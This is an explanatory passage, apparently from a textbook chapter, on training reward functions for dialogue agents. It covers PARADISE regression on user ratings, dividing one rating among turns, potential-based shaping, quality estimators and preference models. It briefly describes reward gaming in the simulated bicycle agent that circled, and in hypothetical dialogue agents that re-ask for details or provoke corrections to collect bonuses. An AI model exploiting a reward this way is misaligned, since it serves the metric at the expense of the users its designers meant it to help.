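Walker calculated the score of each training dialogue and used it as the reward for the final state, with a reward of zero for every other state. The variables that controlled ELVIS allowed 110,592 combinations, far too many to learn from 219 dialogues, so Walker kept only 18 states. These states recorded whether ELVIS had the user's name, who had the initiative, how far the user had got with the errands, and whether the user wanted to read or summarise messages. They still allowed 1,062,882 different policies.

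The logs showed how often each action in each state had led to each next state. Value iteration combines these frequencies with the final scores:

$$U_{n+1}(a, S_i) = R(S_i) + \sum_j M^a_{ij} \max_{a'} U_n(a', S_j)$$

Here $U(a, S_i)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $S_i$, $R(S_i)$ is the reward of that state, and $M^a_{ij}$ is the probability that the action leads to state $S_j$. After the user gives a name, for example, ELVIS must choose who leads. The value of system initiative is the average value of the states that followed it in the logs, weighted by how often each one followed and assuming the best available choice from there on. Those values depend on later states in turn, through to the end of the call, where the scores are, so an early choice gets credit only through the states it leads to. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the values barely change (Walker's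 threshold was 5% of the range of scores). The policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

The learned policy used system initiative and read the first matching message aloud. It summarised messages by both sender and subject at the start of a call, and later by whichever suited the folder. It preferred system initiative because recognition averaged 0.88 in those calls, against 0.72 under mixed initiative, and recognition has by far the largest weight in the reward function. Mixed-initiative calls were shorter, at 17.0 user turns against 21.5, but the reward function does not favour shorter calls. Walker argues that task completion alone would have been useless as a reward, because users could finish the tasks with any version of ELVIS.

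### Did users like the result?

Six new users made 18 calls to a version of ELVIS with the learned policy. Walker had simplified the policy to use one kind of summary throughout, because outside an experiment the system would have no information about how far an errand had progressed. Satisfaction averaged 31.7, compared with 27.5 in the training calls, a statistically significant difference (p = .047).

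The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Walker compared the six new users with the earlier training calls, without a concurrent control group, so the new users may have been easier to please. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (Walker, Hindle and colleagues, 1997) reports an earlier ELVIS experiment that found significant differences between individual users on several of the same survey questions. The training average also includes mixed-initiative calls. The system-initiative training calls averaged 28.9, so the other learned choices can account for at most 2.8 points of the gain.

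The measures in the reward function did not improve much either. Reported completion rose from 0.85 to 0.94, but recognition slipped from 0.82 to 0.81, rejections stayed at 0.05, and interruptions rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With the standard deviations assumed above, these changes lower the predicted score by only about 0.06. If the learned policy made users happier, it did so mostly in ways the function doesn't measure. Under the usual hand-written rule, which gives 20 points for success and subtracts one per user turn, the reward would have fallen from about −3 for the training calls to about −7 for the test calls, because calls grew from 20.0 to 25.8 user turns.

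### Is satisfaction a weighted sum?

A weighted sum implies that one more repair does the same harm in a call that succeeds as in one that fails. Walker and colleagues adopted this assumption provisionally in the PARADISE paper, noting that later data might require terms for interactions between measures. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, add that linear regression needs a roughly straight-line relationship between each measure and satisfaction. It also needs measures that are not too closely correlated, because close correlation lets small errors in the data change the weights a great deal.

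The relationship between a feature of the dialogue and users' ratings is not always a straight line. In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) studied an in-car music player that could show search results on a screen. Users' ratings of the display rose with the number of songs listed, peaked at about 15, and then fell. A single weight on the number of songs cannot represent this rise and fall, so Rieser and Lemon fitted a curve for this part of their reward. The same problem arises in ELVIS, where Singh and colleagues found that the best dialogue length varied with progress through the task.

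The ratings themselves are open to question. Larsen's *Assessment of Spoken Dialogue System Usability* (2003) found that researchers mostly put together their measures of users' opinions ad hoc, even in well-known schemes such as PARADISE, and rarely validated them. Hajdinjak and Mihelič report a related criticism by Hone and Graham, that adding up the answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. The PARADISE survey covers both the clarity of a synthetic voice and whether the user would call again, but a policy that chooses what to say next has little influence on the voice. Hajdinjak and Mihelič therefore suggest adding up only the answers that concern the part of the system under study. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, raises another problem, that users read the same question differently. A more flexible regression model would not fix either problem.

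### Do the weights carry over to other systems and users?

The PARADISE paper cautioned researchers about applying a fitted function to other agents or tasks. Later studies fitted their own, including Litman and Pan's *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999), which used 20 users of TOOT, the train-timetable system. Hajdinjak and Mihelič ran two experiments with a telephone weather service in which a hidden person listened to the callers, so that recognition errors would not hide the effects of other factors. That person also chose the replies in the first experiment, while a program chose them in the second.

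| System | Data | Fitted function (normalised measures) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS, 1997 | 36 dialogues | 0.63 recognition − 0.32 user turns | 42% |
| TOOT, 1999 | 80 dialogues | 0.45 recognition + 0.33 success − 0.14 time | 55% |
| ELVIS, 2000 | 219 dialogues | 0.27 reported success + 0.54 recognition − 0.09 interruptions + 0.15 rejections | 39% |
| Weather, replies chosen by a person | 76 users | −0.69 "no data" replies − 0.16 pointers to available data | 58% |
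| Weather, replies chosen by a program | 68 users | −0.30 checking questions + 0.18 kappa − 0.23 time | 26% |

Recognition has the largest weight in all three studies with a real recogniser. The rest of the function varies, even between the two ELVIS studies. Task success is missing from the 1997 function because users completed 33 of the 36 tasks, and regression cannot estimate the importance of something that hardly varies. An agent trained on that function would get no direct reward for completing a task.

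Hajdinjak and Mihelič got the percentages for the two weather functions after removing about a tenth of the data as outliers. Before that, the functions explained only 44% and 18%. The two functions have no measure in common, although the service and the survey were the same. Hajdinjak and Mihelič think this is because of the two ways of choosing replies. If so, the weights depend on the agent, which is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, because training replaces the agent whose dialogues were used to calculate the weights.

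Functions fitted to one system or group of users have had mixed success in predicting satisfaction in others. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) report that their models generalised well across two systems. In a study of 544 dialogues, Walker, Kamm and Litman found that a function fitted to ELVIS explained 55% of the variance in satisfaction with TOOT and 36% with ANNIE, a system for voice dialling and messages. But a function fitted to novices explained 47% of the variance among them and only 4% among experienced users of ANNIE. Walker had raised this possibility for ELVIS, because all its users were beginners and regular users might come to want something different.

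Rieser and Lemon tested a fitted reward more thoroughly. They fitted it to data from 21 people who used the music player in a driving simulator while a hidden person acted as the system. The function predicted how easy users found the task from the dialogue's length, its success and the rating of the display, but it explained only 14% of the variance. Still, when 17 new people tried a policy trained with this reward and one copied from the hidden operators, they rated the tasks easier with the trained policy (5.51 against 4.78 out of 7). Because the same people used both policies, this comparison avoids the main weakness of the ELVIS test.

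Rieser and Lemon then fitted the function again to each policy's dialogues. The two new functions were nearly identical, while the original gave more weight to success and less to length and the display. All three had typical prediction errors of 15% to 18% of the largest possible error. Rieser and Lemon take this as evidence that such models can predict accurately despite a poor fit, but this overstates the original function's accuracy. After adjustment for the number of predictors, it explains 12% of the variance, so its typical error is only about 6% smaller than that of always guessing the average rating.

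*Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation* (2016) describes having to compute new weights for every system as a drawback of PARADISE. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, researchers used the framework much less by 2021 because newer chatbots were too complex for it to assess well.

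## How can one rating for a whole dialogue be divided among its turns?

Walker rewarded ELVIS only at the end of each call, which works but is slow. Suppose the caller in the restaurant example rates the six-turn call 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The rating covers the greeting, the question about the area and the check on English food, though perhaps only the check saved the booking. The agent can learn this only by comparing many calls with and without the check. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace this problem in language models to the same cause, a reward that is zero at every step except the last.

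Another drawback of placing the rating on the last turn is that discounting shrinks it more in longer dialogues. With a discount factor of 0.9, a final reward of 0.6 adds 0.35 to the return of a six-turn call but only 0.08 to that of a twenty-turn call, even if both callers were equally satisfied. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats the rating as a measurement of the whole return and infers the rewards that would produce it.

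### Regression on discounted counts

Suppose the reward for being in state $s$ is a weighted sum of the state's features, $r_\theta(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features and $\theta$ lists their weights. The weights are the same at every turn, so they can move outside the sum that defines the return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t) = \theta^\top \mu(h), \qquad \mu(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)$$

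Here $h$ is the dialogue, with states $s_0$ to $s_T$. If a feature is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, its entry in $\mu(h)$ counts the times the event happens, with later occurrences discounted. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an event that happens at the second and fourth turns has a count of 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629.

The unknown rewards are now the weights of an ordinary linear regression. With ratings $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for $n$ dialogues, the least-squares estimate is

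$$\theta_n = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v_i - \theta^\top \mu(h_i)\right)^2 = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu(h_i)\mu(h_i)^\top\right)^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu(h_i)\, v_i$$

PARADISE also regresses ratings on measures of the call, but here every measure is a sum over turns, so its weight can serve as the reward for a single occurrence. The percentage of utterances that a user interrupted isn't such a sum, so it couldn't be used this way.

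In an invented example, the restaurant agent takes three calls, and later rewards are not discounted. The two features are the number of times the caller corrects the agent and the number of bookings.

| Call | Corrections | Bookings | Rating | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The sums in the formula are

$$\sum_i \mu(h_i)\mu(h_i)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sum_i \mu(h_i)\,v_i = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

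For example, the 5 is the sum of squares of the corrections column, 0² + 2² + 1². Solving gives $\theta = (-0.4,\ 1.0)$, so each correction subtracts 0.4 from the total reward and a booking adds 1. If the corrections in call B come at the second and fourth turns and the booking at the sixth, the turn rewards are 0, −0.4, 0, −0.4, 0 and 1. They add up to 0.2, close to the caller's rating of 0.3, and the agent now gets a negative reward at the turns where something went wrong.

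### When several divisions fit equally well

The formula inverts a matrix, which is possible only if no feature's counts are a weighted sum of the others'. Suppose the agent repeats its question after every correction, and a third feature counts repeated questions. Its values for the three calls are 0, 2 and 1, the same as for corrections, so only the sum of the two weights affects the fit. Weights of −0.4 and 0 give the same returns as −0.2 and −0.2, or as 0.6 and −1.0. More calls to the same agent would not help determine each weight, because the two events would still always occur together.

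El Asri and colleagues had this problem in 2012 with a telephone system that booked technician visits. They gave each transition between states its own weight. One part of the dialogue always led back to the part before it, so the transition into it and the transition back always occurred together. Other transitions depended on each other less directly.

The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large weights. A common version minimises

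$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v_i - \theta^\top \mu(h_i)\right)^2 + \delta^2 \sum_{j} \theta_j^2$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\delta$ is very small, the fit hardly changes, but the penalty breaks the tie. The pair −0.2 and −0.2 has a sum of squares of 0.08, against 0.16 for −0.4 and 0, so it wins. El Asri and colleagues used a close relative of this formula. The equal split comes from the penalty and says nothing about whether callers minded the correction or the repeated question.

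This is harmless as long as the two events occur together, because every division then gives each dialogue the same return. But training may produce a policy that separates them. If a correction has a weight of 0.6 and a repeated question −1.0, an agent that stopped repeating its question would gain 0.6 every time it provoked a correction. With the equal split, it would halve its penalty for each correction, whether or not callers were happier.

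### The 740 rated calls

El Asri and colleagues tested their rewards on 740 calls to the technician system. At each of eight decision points, the system chose only whether to speak in a neutral, calm or dynamic style. They had designed the method for experts' scores, but in this test users rated their own calls from −1 to 1, in a questionnaire like the one PARADISE uses.

They described the dialogue with nine summary states. Each decision point had one state except the last, which marked calls without an appointment and had separate states for shorter and longer calls. In early trials the rewards were consistently wrong for calls in which the user hung up, so they added a state for hanging up.

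They fitted the rewards to 540 calls and compared returns with ratings on the other 200. The average gap was 0.29 for least squares and 0.31 for a method based on reward shaping, each about 15% of the width of the scale. The paper does not give the error of always guessing the average rating, so it is hard to judge how much the rewards explain. When the researchers replaced the ratings with a formula for task completion, time-outs, rejections and turns, the errors fell to 0.07 and 0.03. Both methods can therefore recover a score that depends on what the system records. Much of the larger error with users' ratings probably comes from inconsistent ratings and from things the system did not record.

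Some users accepted an appointment they had not planned and then gave the call a very low rating. The system recorded the same final state for these calls as for correct bookings, and both methods gave them high returns. Because one reward had to cover both kinds of booking, it was too high for wrong appointments and too low for right ones. Dividing the rating more finely among turns would not fix this unless some feature distinguished the two kinds of booking.

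### Rewards for progress

*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. If the designer chooses them badly, the agent learns the wrong thing. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Similarly, a dialogue agent that gets a bonus for every detail it obtains could earn extra bonuses by discarding the type of food the user wants and asking for it again.

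Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and sets the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is the number of details the agent knows, and there is no discount. Learning the food type then earns 1 and losing it costs 1, so asking again gains nothing overall. Across the whole dialogue, the potentials of the states in between cancel:

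$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that, in tasks that end, final states must have a potential of zero. The agent then loses on its last turn whatever extra reward it has built up, so the added rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$. Because the policy does not affect the starting state, every policy's expected return from that state shifts by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

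A poor potential therefore affects only how fast the agent learns. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy, because the agent can then choose well by looking just one step ahead. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for a common type of learner, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as initial value estimates.

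The second method of El Asri and colleagues uses the ratings to estimate the value $V(s)$ of each summary state, then rewards each transition with $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$ and adds $V(s_0)$ at the start. By the same cancellation, the return is $\gamma^T V(s_T)$, where $V(s_T)$ estimates the rating of dialogues that end in state $s_T$. Two dialogues with the same length and final state therefore get the same return, whatever happened in between. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't help here, because the method has no underlying reward for the shaping to preserve and its final potentials are not zero. El Asri and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the final state is a good indicator of how the dialogue went.

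Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that replacing the reward in this way changes the optimal policy. They instead kept the usual hand-written reward and added shaping to it. Their potential comes from a recurrent neural network, which reads a dialogue turn by turn and carries information forward from earlier turns. It converts the 147 numbers that describe each turn into one output $r_t$, and training minimises

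$$\left(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the return under the usual rule. This is the least-squares problem again, with a network in place of the weighted sum. The outputs are estimates of turn rewards, yet Su and colleagues used them as potentials, as if each one measured how promising the state was. By the theorem, this mismatch should affect only the speed of learning.

The shaping sped up learning. Su and colleagues trained the network on 18,000 simulated dialogues, then looked at an agent's first 1,000 training dialogues with a simulated user. The agent with the network's shaping learned fastest. An agent with hand-written shaping, which required knowledge of the user's goal, came second, and one with no shaping came last. With people recruited through Mechanical Turk, the agent with the network's shaping again did better than the one with no shaping early in the 400 training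 dialogues. Su and colleagues averaged each learning curve in this second experiment over only three policies.

### Do agents learn more from divided ratings?

In *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013) compared rewards divided among turns with a single score at the end of the dialogue. They simulated restaurant dialogues in which the agent acted at random, then scored each dialogue with a formula that added points for correct details and subtracted points for missing details, wrong details and turns. They trained a policy with each type of reward on these same dialogues and tested each policy on 200 new ones.

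| Reward | Score, 600 training dialogues | Score, 2,300 training dialogues | Turns (600) | Details confirmed, of 3 (600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Least squares | 0.062 ± 0.10 | 0.08 ± 0.10 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Score at the end | 0.007 ± 0.10 | 0.04 ± 0.11 | 8.6 | 0.8 |

The order matches the theory, but the 95% intervals overlap, and even the largest difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The least-squares rewards ranked dialogues slightly more accurately than the shaping rewards (a rank correlation with the true scores of 0.84 against 0.81), but the policy trained on the least-squares rewards scored lower. If that difference is real, a reward's accuracy on recorded dialogues does not fully predict how well it trains an agent.

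The 2016 paper tests the least-squares method, which it calls score-based inverse reinforcement learning, on a harder task in which the agent and the user negotiate an appointment. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, whereas this version uses scores and can learn from dialogues produced by any policy. On artificial decision problems with 100 states, the researchers gave two standard inverse methods the same 300 sequences of states without the scores. One matched the score-based method only when the recorded behaviour was optimal in about 60% of states, and the other only when it was optimal in about 40%. With 500 sequences, they needed about 80% and 55%. The paper also bounds the error in terms of the number of features and scored dialogues.

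For the appointment task, the researchers used 1,734 conversations that real users had rated from 1 to 10 to fit a model that predicts the rating from the number of turns, the number of rejections, the recogniser's confidence and task completion. From then on, all users were simulated. The simulated user and the agent shared 30 slots and had a random preference for each, and the user accepted only their five favourites. The agent could accept a slot, propose another, or ask for confirmation in one of two ways. The researchers used the fitted model to score up to 1,500 dialogues in which the agent acted at random, then used least squares to turn these scores into rewards. The agent trained on 5,000 further dialogues.

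| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Rejections | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Trained, 500 scored dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Trained, 1,000 scored dialogues | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained, 1,500 scored dialogues | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Task completion here is the user's preference for the chosen slot plus half the agent's preference, not a success rate, so the trained policy saved nearly two turns per call but settled for appointments about a tenth less suitable. The predicted rating rose by only 0.18 points, and no real user judged whether the shorter calls were worth the less suitable appointments. The same model produced the training and test scores, so any error in its estimate of how much users dislike long calls would have appeared as an improvement. The experiment also did not include an agent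 trained on the same scores without dividing them, so it does not show that the division helped.

### Dividing scores for language-model agents

Conversations with language-model agents can be much longer. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) still uses the sum rule, fitting a neural reward for each utterance so that the rewards add up to one score given after the conversation. It uses sampling to reduce the computation.

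*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide the score. The data are 1,656 video conversations between pairs of people, averaging 159 turns. After each conversation, participants rated how positive they had felt. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini each transcript with the final score and prompted it to divide the score among one speaker's utterances so that the shares added up to the total. In a second version, o3-mini also received descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and facial expressions. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the shares from text alone and used its predictions as the reward to train Meta's Llama 2.

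In one test, 300 crowd workers said they would talk again to the model trained on text-only shares 20.0% of the time, and to the model whose shares also drew on the added descriptions 21.3% of the time. The figure was 16.3% for the untrained Llama and 2.3% for one trained on shares computed by least squares alone. An earlier method, which combined least squares with hand-designed rules for facial expressions, scored highest at 23.3%. The researchers trained each model only once, so the small differences among the top three are weak evidence of which is best.

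The language model's shares added up to the right totals far more accurately than the other methods' did, but many different divisions have the same total. A separate check compared the rewards for utterances that the listener received with a positive expression with the rewards for other utterances. The text-only version showed no difference (−0.001), and the version with descriptions showed a small one (0.012). According to the paper, small changes to the prompt can also change the division considerably.

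*Sotopia-RL* (2025) deals with negotiation and other social tasks, where someone can say the right thing and still fail. It converts feedback on the whole conversation into rewards for each utterance on several dimensions. It reports goal-completion scores of 8.31 out of 10 on the full benchmark and 7.17 on its hard subset. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) objects that these rewards each assess only a single turn.

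Rewards from language models usually lack the potential-based form, so a bad reward can change the optimal policy (*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, 2026). Bonuses repeated at every step can also favour longer episodes (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026). An agent given a bonus for each pleasant turn might therefore delay finishing the task.

Another approach uses the user's next message as evidence about the turn before it. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, train customer-service agents on groups of simulated conversations about the same task. The usual method compares each conversation's final result with the group's average and gives every turn in that conversation the same credit. Zhao and colleagues also give a turn +1 if the user responds by confirming something, providing requested information or closing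 the conversation, and −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind. They score these marks relative to those at the same point in the other conversations, multiply that score by 0.5 and add it to the credit from the final result.

Across nine test domains, average success rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion, with three training runs for each. A separate run of the smaller model tested whether the reactions themselves were responsible. Success was 39.4% with the correct marks, 34.7% with no marks, 33.9% with marks shifted by one turn, and 32.7% with random marks, so both the content and the timing of the marks seem to matter. The extra term may help partly because the final result often provides no information. In 39% of the smaller model's training groups, the conversations all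 succeeded or all failed, so the comparison gave every turn zero credit.

The gains were uneven. The larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one set of telecom tasks, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, but fell from 69.0% to 62.3% on one set of shop tasks. Shop customers often cannot tell whether the agent has just made the right change to the database, so their next message contains less information about it. Zhao and colleagues state that their extra term is not potential-based, and they limit its weight to keep the final result dominant. The simulated user labelled its own reactions in a form hidden from the agent. Real users provide no such labels, so a working service would have to infer their reactions from their messages.

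Other recent methods collect more evidence about each turn or learn to estimate its value. *TreeHCA* (2026) explores several continuations from intermediate points and credits a turn according to how they end. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit at each tool call, because that is where the agent gets new information. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to estimate the value of whole replies and the tokens within them, and combines the two estimates when updating the agent. Trying different continuations can separate the effects of two events that always occur together in the logs, which regression on those logs cannot do. But it requires a user who can return to the same point in the conversation and a way to score every new ending. A simulator with an automatic check provides both, but a real caller goes through the conversation only once and gives one rating.

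## How is a reward model trained as a classifier?

Regression treats a label as a quantity, so the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A classifier can learn directly from labels that are not quantities, such as whether a dialogue succeeded or which of two replies an annotator chose. Designers then need only a rule to convert the classifier's probabilities into a reward.

### Success or failure of a whole dialogue

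In 2015, Su and colleagues trained a classifier on simulated dialogues to let a restaurant agent learn from callers whose goals nobody had recorded.

The reward model takes 617 numbers as input for each turn. Of these, 575 represent the belief state, 21 identify the type of the user's most likely utterance, 20 identify the agent's action, and one gives the turn number as a fraction of the 30-turn limit. Su and colleagues chose these inputs to cover roughly what a person would need to know to rate a transcript.

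Calls vary in length, so the network has to condense any number of turns into one prediction. Su and colleagues tried two designs. Their recurrent network updates a summary of 300 numbers at each turn and makes its prediction from the final summary. Their convolutional network arranges the turns in a grid, slides 50 pattern detectors along it, and keeps only the strongest match for each detector, so a call of any length becomes 50 numbers.

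In the version that later trained agents, the output is the probability $p$ that the dialogue succeeded. The loss is the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the network outputs 0.9 for a dialogue that succeeded, the loss is 0.11. If the dialogue failed, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

To get a reward, Su and colleagues rounded the probability. A dialogue with $p$ above 0.5 earned 20 points, any other earned none, and each turn cost a point as usual. A doubtful 0.51 therefore earned as much as a near-certain 0.99. (The Gaussian-process classifier that the group published in 2016 uses this uncertainty to decide when to ask the user.)

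They trained networks to predict the return instead. One version treated each possible return as a category and spread each target over neighbouring categories, so that predicting 13 for a return of 14 gave a smaller loss than predicting −10.

With 18,000 training dialogues, every version classified more than 93% of test dialogues correctly. All the training dialogues had a 15% error rate in the agent's understanding of the user, while one of the two test sets included rates from 0% to 45%. With only 1,000 training dialogues, the plain success-or-failure networks were the most accurate, and the recurrent design was usually more accurate than the convolutional one. At 93% accuracy, about one dialogue in 14 gets 20 points too many or too few.

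Su and colleagues argue that the classifier should also work on dialogues with people, even though people forget parts of their task. A simulated user never forgets, so a failure label nearly always means that the agent did not provide something the user asked for. A network that has learned to detect this should classify the Cote call as a success, because the participant never asked for the address.

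Su and colleagues tested the idea with people from Mechanical Turk. They trained three policies on the recurrent network's predictions and three on the check against the assigned task, using 500 dialogues for each policy. The first group could use every call. The second could use only calls on which the user's verdict agreed with the check, so each policy needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. They then switched off learning and collected 100 more calls per policy. Users rated 89.5% of calls successful for the policies trained on predictions and 84.9% for the others. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it, but the network evidently did no worse than a check that required knowing the user's goal.

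Most of the 617 numbers describe the agent's beliefs about Cambridge restaurants, so a hotel agent would need a new classifier, and probably a new simulator to train it. The numbers also depend on the agent's understanding of the call, so if the agent confidently misheard "Spanish" as "English" throughout, the classifier would have little evidence of the mistake.

### A grade for every exchange

Interaction Quality, a measure that Ultes and Schmitt developed, can be estimated without any information about the task. Experts grade each exchange from 5 (satisfied) to 1 (extremely unsatisfied) based on the call up to that point. The LEGO corpus, the usual training data, has 200 calls from people who wanted bus times in Pittsburgh. Three experts graded each of the 4,885 exchanges, and the median of the three grades is the label for that exchange.

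Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, predicts the grade from five features of each exchange: whether the speech recogniser succeeded, how confident it was, whether the agent repeated its previous question, what general type of action the agent took, and whether the agent was confirming something. An earlier estimator, a support vector machine, also needed hand-designed totals and averages over the last three exchanges and the whole call. Ultes's estimator is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the exchanges so far both forwards and backwards, and it learns which earlier exchanges matter to the current grade.

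The network outputs a probability for each of the five grades, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct grade. This loss ignores the order of the grades. If the correct grade is 5 and the network gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 is on grade 4 or grade 1.

Averaged over the five grades, the BiLSTM classified 54% of exchanges correctly, compared with 44% for the support vector machine, 69% for human experts, and the 20% that would be expected from random guessing. The BiLSTM was within one grade of the label 94% of the time, which matters more for a reward than exact accuracy because a near miss changes the reward only slightly.

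Earlier papers had reported better results for weaker methods because their training and test sets contained parts of the same calls. Each exchange's label covers the call up to that point, so the first ten exchanges of a call could be a training example and the first eleven a test example. Tested this way, a BiLSTM scored 78%, well above the human experts. When Ultes kept each call's exchanges in the same set, the advantage disappeared, and the support vector machine fell from 55% to 44%.

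To turn the final grade $q$ of a call with $T$ turns into a return, Ultes uses

$$R = 5(q - 1) - T$$

The six-turn restaurant call from the beginning gets a reward of 14 if the final grade is 5, the same as under the success rule. It gets 4 for a grade of 3 and −6 for a grade of 1.

*Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the two rules disagree. A caller asked for expensive European food. The agent repeated its welcome, asked about the price range three times, asked about the area, and then suggested a café. The call took seven turns and counted as a success, so the success rule gives it 13 points. The estimator graded it 1, so the other rule gives it −7.

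None of the features is specific to buses, so the same estimator can supply rewards in other domains. In the 2017 experiments, Ultes and colleagues used the support vector machine trained on bus calls to reward agents in six other domains. They trained each policy on 1,000 simulated dialogues, tested it on 100, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the results at a 15% error rate. The first number in each pair is for policies trained on task success, and the second for policies trained on estimated quality.

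| Domain | Task success | Estimated quality | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 86% / 85% | 3.51 / 3.76 | 5.2 / 4.9 |
| Cambridge hotels | 79% / 66% | 2.69 / 3.21 | 7.3 / 6.5 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 58% / 65% | 2.50 / 3.25 | 8.0 / 6.6 |
| San Francisco hotels | 71% / 67% | 2.61 / 3.07 | 7.0 / 6.7 |
| Laptops | 59% / 63% | 2.12 / 2.97 | 9.0 / 6.7 |
| TVs | 85% / 78% | 2.85 / 3.44 | 6.8 / 5.9 |

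Ultes and colleagues made 18 comparisons across error rates of 0%, 15% and 30%, and estimated quality was higher with the quality reward in all of them. This was close to inevitable, because the same estimator supplied the reward and measured quality. Four of the differences in task success were statistically significant, and the quality reward did worse in all four. The transfer is still impressive, since the estimator had no information about what the user wanted or whether the user got it. With the more accurate BiLSTM, Ultes again found higher estimated satisfaction and similar success rates, and the policies were more robust to noise.

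The 2017 paper also reports a test in which people used the Cambridge restaurant system. Policies trained on estimated quality succeeded as often as those trained on success and seemed to satisfy users slightly more. A third group, trained on the users' own satisfaction ratings, did slightly better still on satisfaction. With only two policies per reward, the order is uncertain, but the estimator appears most useful when users will not give ratings.

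Ultes and colleagues point out that 200 labelled dialogues were enough for their estimator, while a success classifier typically needs 1,000. This comparison slightly understates the labelling work the estimator needed, because three experts graded every exchange, so the 200 dialogues required 14,655 separate judgements.

### A choice between two replies

For language-model assistants, the standard label is a preference pair. The reward model receives the conversation and one reply and outputs a score $r$. It scores both replies in the pair separately, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the two scores into the probability that an annotator chooses the better one:

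$$P(\text{better reply chosen}) = \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

Suppose the agent could either confirm that the caller wants English food or book a table at once, and the annotator prefers the confirmation. If the model scores the confirmation 2.0 and the booking 0.8, the difference is 1.2. Since $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the confirmation is 1/1.30, or 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. If the annotator had preferred the booking, the loss would be 1.46.

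Training raises the score of the preferred reply and lowers the other. The size of the adjustment is one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's preference, here 0.23. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no effect, while a careless mistake in labeling an obvious pair causes a large adjustment in the wrong direction.

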